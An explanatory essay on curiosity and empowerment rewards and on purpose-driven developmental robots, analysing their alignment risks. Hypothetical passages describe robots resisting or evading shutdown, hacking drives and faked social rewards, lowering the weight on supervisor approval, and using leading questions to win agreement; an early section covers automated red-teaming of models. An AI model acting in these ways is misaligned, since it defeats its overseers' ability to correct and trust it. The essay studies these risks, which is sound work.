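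Questions also take up people's time and attention. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that programming can feel burdensome when an assistant keeps asking for clarification.

### Searching for a model's failures

Before releasing a model, developers try to find situations in which it misbehaves. If an automated tester gets a reward for every failure it finds, it can find one and then keep producing variations on it. A curiosity reward would make this repetition less rewarding. The tester would predict how the model would respond to each test, and would get more reward for tests that improved its predictions.

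The 2018 study accidentally showed how curiosity can expose a fault. When Burda and colleagues let curious agents control both paddles in Pong, the agents learned to keep the ball in play. Their rallies eventually got so long that the emulator running the game stopped responding to the agents and began cycling through random background colours. Someone playing to win would have been unlikely to discover this fault.

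Gaming the reward does less damage in testing than in most other uses, because a tester that cheats inside an isolated test wastes computing time but doesn't hurt anyone. However, surprise is a poor measure of harm. A tester rewarded for surprise might spend longer on a model's unusual limericks than on its leaks of passwords, so developers would still have to score how serious each failure is.

A tester that seeks learning progress can also miss rare, unpredictable failures. If a model misbehaves once in ten thousand attempts, for no reason the tester can detect, the tester's predictions don't improve and it moves on to other behavior, even though developers would very much want to know about the failure. They could reasonably use a curious tester alongside a fixed set of tests, but they shouldn't take the fact that it moved on as a sign that the model is safe.

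### Empowerment

Another intrinsic reward, empowerment, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005. In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) proposed it as a way to make robots safer. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which require robots to avoid harming people, obey them, and protect themselves, in that order of priority. Salge and Polani doubted that robots would understand a word like "harm", so they looked for a quantity a robot could calculate instead. Quanta Magazine's *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World* (2017) presented their work as a different approach to a problem that also concerned MIRI and OpenAI.

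If A stands for the agent's possible actions and S for what it senses afterwards, then

empowerment = max I(A; S)

The mutual information I(A; S) measures, in bits, how much the choice of action reveals about the result. Empowerment is its maximum over every possible way of choosing among the actions. If each action has a definite result, the formula reduces to log₂ N, where N is the number of different results the agent can produce. A robot in an open room that can reach eight places has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. In a corridor where it can reach only two, it has 1 bit, and if it breaks down it has none. An agent that maximises empowerment seeks options but doesn't necessarily use them. Salge and Polani's example is an agent that prefers to be able to jump off a cliff but doesn't jump.

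They describe three versions. A robot that maximises its own empowerment will tend to protect itself. If it maximises a person's empowerment, it will tend to protect that person and keep out of their way. If it maximises the person's influence over what the robot senses, it will tend to stay within reach and respond reliably. In one simulation, a laser beam blocked a person's path but couldn't damage the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, so the robot had a reason to block the laser without any rule about lasers or injuries.

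Ellis and colleagues applied the idea to AI coding assistants, which often write a large block of code based on a wrong guess about what the programmer wants. They trained an assistant to write only the predictable part and then stop, which doesn't require knowing the programmer's goal. Suppose a language model gives the next three words probabilities of 90%, 80% and 20%. The chance of getting the first two right is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%, but the chance of getting all three right is only about 14%. With a threshold of 50%, the assistant learns to write two words and leave the third to the programmer. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time and accepted its suggestions 31% more often. These results are encouraging, although saving programmers some routine typing empowers them only modestly.

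A robot that maximises its own empowerment is close to what safety researchers fear most. In another of Salge and Polani's simulations, a safety mechanism switched the robot off whenever it got too near a person. Its empowerment within that distance was zero, so it had a reason to keep away from the person. Rewarding the person's influence over the robot gave it an opposing reason to stay near the shutdown distance, where that influence was greatest. Salge and Polani acknowledge that control over a shared object is limited, so the robot may gain it at the person's expense. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) treats an agent's empowerment as an indication of its capability. Developers might do better to monitor empowerment than to reward it.

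Maximising people's empowerment avoids the worst of this, but having options isn't the same as having a good life. Someone who has a child gives up many options and may be very glad of it, while a robot that counted options might try to prevent it. The robot's behaviour also depends on how far ahead it looks. Salge and Polani note that a short-sighted robot would object to any restriction on what people can do now, even an environmental law that prevents damage later. When several people are involved, someone must also decide whose power counts, because helping a burglar into a house reduces the owner's power. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises the original measure for ignoring this problem, as well as whether people achieve their goals and how well they can reason about their choices.

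### Musk's curious AI

In July 2023 Elon Musk said his new company, xAI, would make advanced AI safe by making it "maximally curious". He thought such an AI would be on humanity's side because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming morality into an AI, which raises the question of whose morality to use.

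Scott Alexander sympathised with that last concern. But in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he pointed out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that this "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also decide that simulated people took fewer resources to study than real ones.

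Experiments offer little support for Musk's claim. In the 2018 study, curiosity often led agents to do what people wanted, but the agents were playing games that people had designed to reward exploration. In the Playground Experiment, the robot dog's interest in its toys led it to bite and hit them.

Alexander also observed that by some formal definitions of complexity, random noise is more complex than people, so a curious AI might want to replace us with it. This is the noisy TV problem on a much larger scale. A machine that seeks learning progress would avoid it, since there is nothing to learn from noise, but would also lose interest in whatever it had already learned to predict. People would hold its attention only while it was still learning about them, and Alexander expects that a superintelligence would eventually turn to other things.

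Until then, a curious machine might give people a great deal of attention. In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) put a curious robot among objects that communicated and objects that didn't, to explore the idea that children discover communication through play. Curiosity could plausibly draw a machine to people in the same way, because their responses are complicated but learnable. But the machine would be just as interested in how someone reacts to bad news as to good, and might upset them to find out. To be concerned for people, it would need a reward that depends on how they fare.

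No one knows how to give an AI exactly the curiosity they intend, either. Alexander imagines an AI that is rewarded for exploring jungles and distant moons, and ends up wanting to know the position of every atom in the solar system. It would behave well in training, but once powerful enough it might destroy the solar system, because an empty one is easy to know completely. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, using xAI's own model, Grok. The company told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". This is good evidence that xAI had poor control over its model, but weak evidence about curiosity, because an instruction about controversial claims is not a curiosity reward.

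The forum post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes people who want the truth because it helps them achieve something else from those who want it for its own sake, like a child who loves dinosaurs. An AI could be curious for the first reason while working for someone. Alexander notes that a person whose AI follows orders can tell it to be as curious as possible, then tell it to stop if it starts dissecting people. An AI that cared only about satisfying its curiosity would have no reason to obey such orders.

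## How can a robot that sets its own goals be kept to human purposes?

A robot driven only by curiosity learns whatever it can from its surroundings. In a family home, that could include how to open a handbag or what happens when a wine glass rolls off the table. Gianluca Baldassarre of Italy's National Research Council and Richard Duro of the University of A Coruña in Spain want to give such a robot a purpose as well, and let it work out its own goals within that purpose. Their work is the clearest case so far of developmental roboticists addressing alignment.

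In the March 2024 version of *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024) called value alignment "beyond the scope of this article". They mentioned that a curious robot might search a personal bag or enter a forbidden room, but they worried more about wasted learning. A robot that learns a little about everything in a kitchen, for example, may be no good at sorting fruit when someone asks it to. By December 2025 they had rewritten the paper around what they call the autonomy-alignment problem, how to let a robot learn freely while keeping it to what people want it to learn, do and avoid. The revised paper also surveys alignment research on reward hacking, safe exploration and shutdown.

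The European Union paid for much of this through a project called PILLAR-Robots. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the project aimed to build and validate working demonstrations, so the framework was meant to be put into practice.

### Purposes, desires and goals

The framework has three levels. A purpose is what a designer or user wants from the robot, such as fruit sorted into separate containers. The robot's internal version of a purpose is called a "desire", though the term doesn't imply feelings. Some desires are needs, such as keeping the battery charged, which the designer builds in. Others are missions, which the robot learns after it starts work, usually from its user.

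A goal is a state of the world that would satisfy a desire in a particular place. If the desire is to sort fruit, the goal in one kitchen might be bananas in a basket and pineapples in a case, while in another it might be apples in a pot and pears on a plate. The robot finds these goals itself, so nobody has to specify them for each kitchen.

Duro's group runs its robots on a control program called e-MDB, which turns each need or mission into a number called a drive. The drive measures how far the robot is from satisfying that need or mission, and a goal is a state that reduces the drive, as *Autonomous Generation of Sub-goals for Lifelong Learning in Robots* (2025) explains.

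A person and a robot perceive the same kitchen through different senses, so Baldassarre and colleagues define alignment by the states of the world that each would accept. In simplified notation, for any domain d (a set of surroundings together with the robot's body):

H(d) = the states that fulfil the person's purpose

R(d) = the states that satisfy the robot's desire

The robot is aligned if H(d) = R(d) in every domain d, which Baldassarre and colleagues call "triangular alignment". They add that the robot may still be useful if the two only partly overlap, and that researchers could develop ways to measure the overlap.

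Suppose a person wants two baskets filled, each with a single kind of fruit, but the robot has learned only to fill them. Each basket holds two pieces of fruit, and there are four apples on the table. The robot can divide the apples between the baskets in six ways. All six meet both the robot's goal and the person's, so the two are perfectly aligned in this domain.

Then someone replaces two of the apples with pears. There are still six ways to fill the baskets, and the robot accepts all of them, but only two keep the apples and pears apart. If the robot chooses at random, it will be right a third of the time. The robot has not changed, and no amount of watching it handle apples would have revealed that it accepts mixed baskets.

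Baldassarre and colleagues also distinguish two things a user might ask for. One user needs the robot to reliably reach at least one state that fulfils the purpose. Another wants to choose among such states later, so the robot has to master as many of them as possible. The basket-filling robot formally meets the first user's condition, because the sorted baskets are among the arrangements it accepts, but its goal doesn't favour them over the others. The training score suggested for the second case averages the robot's skill over the states in its own goal. A robot that could produce all six arrangements would get the highest score, although the person would object to four of them.

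### Getting a purpose into a robot

The 2024 version of the framework lists five open problems. Four arise even with a single robot: giving it the right desires, connecting those desires to goals in each new place, focusing its exploration, and deciding between conflicting desires. The fifth is how several robots can share a purpose.

A designer can solve the first problem by building the purpose in as a need, but can't build in wishes that users will have later. For those, the robot could infer a mission from examples of finished work, or the user could state the purpose in a sentence that the robot adopts as its mission. Baldassarre and colleagues point out that the user and the robot may still connect the same words to different things. A robot told to put one kind of fruit in each basket has to know whether red and green apples count as one kind.

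*Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes* (Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre, 2025) tested whether a purpose can focus a robot's curiosity. A simulated robot arm was placed on a table with two boxes and a red, a green and a blue cube. The user gave the robot a purpose, such as learning to manipulate blue objects, and a language model identified the relevant objects. The arm started each session near one of those objects. Its reward had three equal parts, for novelty, for having the gripper within 15 centimetres of a relevant object, and for lifting the object at least 5 centimetres.

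This robot did much better with the cube relevant to its purpose than two systems that explored without a purpose. It also learned, without direct reward, to place that cube in a box, which the other systems didn't begin to learn. It did somewhat worse with the other cube, as expected given its focus on the first. Cartoni and colleagues trained it only three times per condition, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The purpose only made the robot favor some objects. It didn't rule out any actions, so a robot on its way to the blue cube could still have knocked the red one off the table.

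Baldassarre and colleagues illustrate conflicts between desires with a thought experiment. A robot has a need for energy and a social need, which it satisfies by being with a smiling person. Charging is worth more when the battery is low, so at 30% charge it is worth 0.7. The robot learns by exploring that people smile at it by day and sleep at night. Its user then gives it a mission to visit people during the day, with each visit worth 1 point.

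The robot also visits people at night, because the mission doesn't discourage it. So the user adds a penalty of 10 points for each night visit and a reward of up to 1 point for charging at night. If the robot visits a sleeping person and then charges, it now scores −10 + 1 = −9. Baldassarre and colleagues remark that the user might later find the charging reward too weak and also have to forbid daytime charging. The example is realistic about how people specify what they want, but the user discovers each missing rule by watching the robot break it, which is tolerable when the harm is as minor as interrupted sleep.

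They suggest two ways to settle such conflicts. The designer can rank desires strictly, so that the robot has to satisfy safety up to some threshold before it attends to anything else, or the robot can weigh them against each other. With weights, even a large penalty leaves room for gambling. A daytime visit earns 2 points in the example, one for the smile and one for the mission. If the robot isn't sure whether it is night, and p is the probability that it is, the expected value of a visit is

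2 × (1 − p) − 10 × p

This is positive as long as p is below one in six, so a robot that estimated a 10% chance of waking someone would go in.

### From a spoken wish to a drive

In October 2026 three of the Spanish researchers, Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro, reported in *From Language to Drives* a way for ordinary users to give a robot a mission by talking to it. They use language models to interpret what the user says, but not to control the robot. They think that handing control to one large model would bypass the exploration and gradual learning that developmental robotics is about, and that nobody could then inspect the robot's motives.

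The system has three modules, each built on a language model. The first rewrites the user's wish as a clear description and asks the user about anything ambiguous. It can also take a picture of the desired result as input. The second breaks the description into missions and gives each a weight. The third writes a drive for each mission as a line of code whose value should be zero only when the mission is complete and should rise smoothly the further the robot is from completing it. If the robot can't do what the user wants, the system is supposed to tell the user.

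The user alone decides when the robot has understood. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues modelled this on ordinary conversation, where people ask "Is this what you meant?" The robot also has a built-in need for alignment, which motivates it to keep asking until it has a coherent account of the purpose.

They tested the first module on three tasks: arranging apples by colour, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders by size. They wrote 15 vague requests for each task, 45 in all, of the kind a non-expert might make, such as "Place the apples where they belong". They then scored how close the module's final description came to an ideal one they had written by hand, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical in meaning).

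The original requests scored between 0.4 and 0.6. When the module couldn't ask questions, a picture helped, clearly on two of the three tasks, but not enough to make the description reliable. When the module could ask questions, the scores were high on all three tasks, with or without a picture. Pictures then mainly shortened the conversations, which averaged 3 rounds with a picture and 4.5 without. Some conversations without a picture took as many as 11 rounds.

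This scale is a crude measure of understanding. A program converts each description into a long list of numbers and compares the lists. Two instructions that differ only in "left" and "right" can come out as nearly identical, even though a robot holding an apple would fail its task if it confused them.

The researchers therefore also had an expert check the missions and drives. Conversation with the user made the missions much more likely to be valid. The drives were nearly always valid for sorting cylinders, but for stacking them the system failed in 6 of 15 cases. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues attribute these failures mostly to ambiguities that the conversation left in the description. They tested drives only from conversations that ended with the user's agreement, so a user can evidently agree to a description that is still too vague for the robot to act on.

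They also found a way to detect the problem. Repeated runs produced essentially the same drives when the description was clear, but often produced different ones when it was ambiguous. They suggest using such differences as a signal to ask the user more. Christiano's team had used disagreements between reward networks in much the same way.

In the last test, the robot had to put a red cylinder in a box, and press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. The system turned this task into drives, and e-MDB learned to satisfy them. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot consistently reached the goal in three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues tested their method in simulation and on a physical robot, but they don't say which produced these figures. They compared the result with a robot that explored only for novelty. That robot had no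 reason to put the cylinder in the box, so a robot with drives written by an engineer would have been a harder comparison.

### Satisfying a drive the wrong way

Alignment research has focused almost entirely on chatbots, as researchers at the University of Pennsylvania complain in Penn Today. Yet several of the problems it studies apply directly to these robots. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of the field, found that concern about unpredictable agents centred on their learning unintended ways to obtain rewards. This is reward hacking, and the drives in the 2026 study offer a good place to look for it because anyone can read them. For the task of arranging apples, with the red one on the right of the table and the green one on the left, the system produced four:

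- red apple in hand (weight 0.2): (1 − g) + distance from hand to red apple
- red apple on the right (weight 0.4): max(0, 0.5 − x of red apple)
- green apple in hand (weight 0.6): (1 − g) + distance from hand to green apple
- green apple on the left (weight 0.8): max(0, x of green apple − 0.5)

Here g is 1 when the gripper holds something and 0 when it doesn't, and x runs from left to right, with 0.5 at the middle of the table. If the red apple is at 0.3, its placement drive is 0.2, and the drive falls to zero as the robot moves the apple to the middle. The drive stays at zero if the apple rolls off the right-hand edge, as long as the sensors still detect it, because the formula has no term for height.

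There is a less obvious problem in the way the drives combine. Suppose the robot has put the red apple at 0.8 and the green one at 0.2, level with each other, and is still holding the green one. Both placement drives are zero, and so is the drive to have the green apple in hand. The hand is 0.6 away from the red apple, which contributes 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the robot now lets go, g falls to 0 and the weighted total becomes

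0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.6) = 0.92

A robot that tried to minimise this total would put both apples in the right places and then never let go of the second one. The control program may avoid this by dealing with missions in order, which is the purpose of the rising weights, but the formulas do not require the robot to let go.

The social rewards in the 2024 thought experiment are easier to exploit. The robot's mission might count as successful when the user says "Robot: well done!", and its social need is met when it perceives a smile. A capable robot could trigger these rewards by playing a recording of the praise or by continually looking at a photograph of someone smiling.

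The expert in the 2026 study was already checking that each drive fell only under the right conditions. An expert can do this for four short formulas, but it would be harder for a household robot with hundreds of missions. Alignment researchers could contribute automated searches for failures, in which a program finds simulated states where the drives are low and asks the user whether the apples are where they should be.

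### Learning the wrong mission

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns a goal that fits its training, then competently pursues that goal in a new situation where it is wrong. The basket-filling robot is an example. The revised purpose framework discusses the problem only under the term "inner alignment", which safety researchers use for whether a trained system pursues the objective its developers trained it on. But the 2024 version already stated that a robot shown finished work in a few places may infer only part of the mission.

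The framework distinguishes missions from goals, and mistakes at the two levels have different consequences. Suppose a robot has learned that going to the corner by the window recharges its battery, and someone then moves the charger. The robot may go to the corner a few more times, but its energy drive won't fall, so the robot has a reason to look elsewhere. A robot that keeps learning can correct a mistaken goal in this way, whereas a language model that has finished training can't.

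When the robot mixes apples and pears in a basket, its drive falls to zero, exactly as it did with apples alone. The robot has no failure to learn from, so a person has to correct the mistaken mission. That person should choose examples that distinguish between the likely interpretations. One demonstration with pears could rule out the wrong interpretation, which a hundred with only apples would not do. The robot could also reopen the conversation when it first sees a pear, much as Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues propose to do when the system produces inconsistent drives.

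### Exploring without breaking things

The purpose framework deals with safe exploration mainly through "avoidance needs", which give negative utility to states such as a person getting hurt. A designer can put these needs at the top of a strict ranking. But a robot that learns from experience may have to break a glass to find out that a broken glass is bad. In the night-visit example, the robot receives its 10-point penalty only once it is in the bedroom.

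A bad answer online can often be withdrawn before it does harm, but robots deal with "inertia, momentum and irreversible effects", according to a Penn engineer quoted by Penn Engineering. So a robot needs some knowledge of danger before it explores, and developmental roboticists have several ways to supply it. The iCub's trainers started in a simulator. Baldassarre and colleagues count an obstacle-avoidance reflex as a need, and a reflex requires no learning, so it works from the first day. The language models in the 2026 study could also help, since their training text includes a great deal about what happens to dropped glasses, but so far the researchers have used them to interpret wishes, not to warn the robot.

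Under a strict ranking, a robot near people would never move, because almost any movement carries some small chance of injury and the robot would have to reduce that chance to zero. The threshold that Baldassarre and colleagues allow for avoids this problem, but someone has to choose it and so decide how much risk the people in the house should bear.

### Correction and shutdown

A user can correct the robot in the 2024 thought experiment at any time by adding a purpose. The robot accepts each addition because it has no concept of its purposes changing and so never plans around it. This may change, because Baldassarre and colleagues want robots that can plan, create new missions as a means to existing ones, and keep themselves charged and undamaged. A robot with all of these abilities could work out that being switched off would prevent its next ten daytime visits and lose it 20 points. The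 review of value alignment calls resistance to correction a serious risk if the agent's values turn out to be wrong.

Giving a robot a need to shut down on command, ranked above all its other needs, may not keep it under control. The robot might only care about obeying commands it hears, and could stay out of earshot to avoid being shut down. If it got positive utility from obeying, it might instead provoke its owner into giving the command. Safety researchers have spent years trying to make an agent indifferent to whether someone presses its off switch, but they have no generally accepted solution. For present robots, an ordinary power switch outside the motivational system is enough, since a robot arm that sorts cylinders cannot stop anyone from using it.

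In an older experiment by the same Spanish group, the robot adjusted the weights of its own drives. *An Autonomous Drive Balancing Strategy for the Design of Purpose* (Romero, Bellas and Duro, 2021) describes a two-armed Baxter robot that assembled parts near a human supervisor. It had drives for finishing parts, for getting a gesture of approval from the supervisor, and for having enough light for its cameras. All three weights started at 0.5, and every 500 time steps the robot could try new ones and keep them if they worked better. Halfway through the 20,000 steps, the task changed so that the robot also had to show the assembled parts to the supervisor. The robot adapted its weights, and Romero and colleagues concluded that the order of the drives mattered more than the exact weights.

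Letting the robot tune its own weights is convenient for a factory, because the designer doesn't have to guess the best ones. A safety researcher would worry that the robot could turn down the weight on human approval. If a robot satisfies more of its drives by ignoring its supervisor, a program that tunes for satisfaction will eventually find weights that make it do so. The score used to judge the weights also has to be independent of them, or the robot could improve its score by lowering them all. The designer could keep most of the benefit by fixing the weight on approval and letting the robot tune the weights on its own tasks.

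The alignment need in the 2026 study has a similar limit. It keeps the robot asking questions until the user agrees, at which point the need is satisfied. A robot that learned from experience how to satisfy this need might discover that leading questions get agreement sooner. The present system isn't trained that way, but Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues want future versions to adapt during long-term contact with people. Those versions would need something that makes them continue to take the user's input into account after the user has agreed.

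### How much misalignment to accept

Duro has since joined philosophers and roboticists in arguing that nobody will ever align such robots completely. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) give four reasons. Not everyone can take part in choosing the robot's values. A short list of values leaves too much open to interpretation, while a long one contains conflicts. People's values change. It may also be impossible to teach a machine all the exceptions and background assumptions that go with those values. They don't think building a machine with its own moral sense would help, because even if that were possible, the machine might arrive at different values.

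Van Lier and colleagues also argue for asking which failures society can accept, rather than trying to match human values as closely as possible, because a robot could match them very closely and still learn one thing that people find intolerable. A playground designer can't stop children from falling, but can keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. Similarly, van Lier and colleagues would accept misalignment if the remaining risk of harm is limited and justified, and if people can revise their assessment of it later.

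This improves on Minai's bounded alignment because it takes the amount of harm into account. But the comparison with a playground is weaker than it looks. Designers know roughly what children do on a climbing frame, whereas van Lier and colleagues themselves stress that nobody knows what an open-ended robot will learn. It is hard to show that a risk is limited without being able to list what might go wrong.

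A designer can also set limits that don't depend on such a list, such as capping the speed and strength of a robot's arm so that it can't hit anyone hard, whatever goal it is pursuing. These physical limits would suit a robot that sorts fruit, but they would do little to contain one that could also send messages or spend its owner's money.
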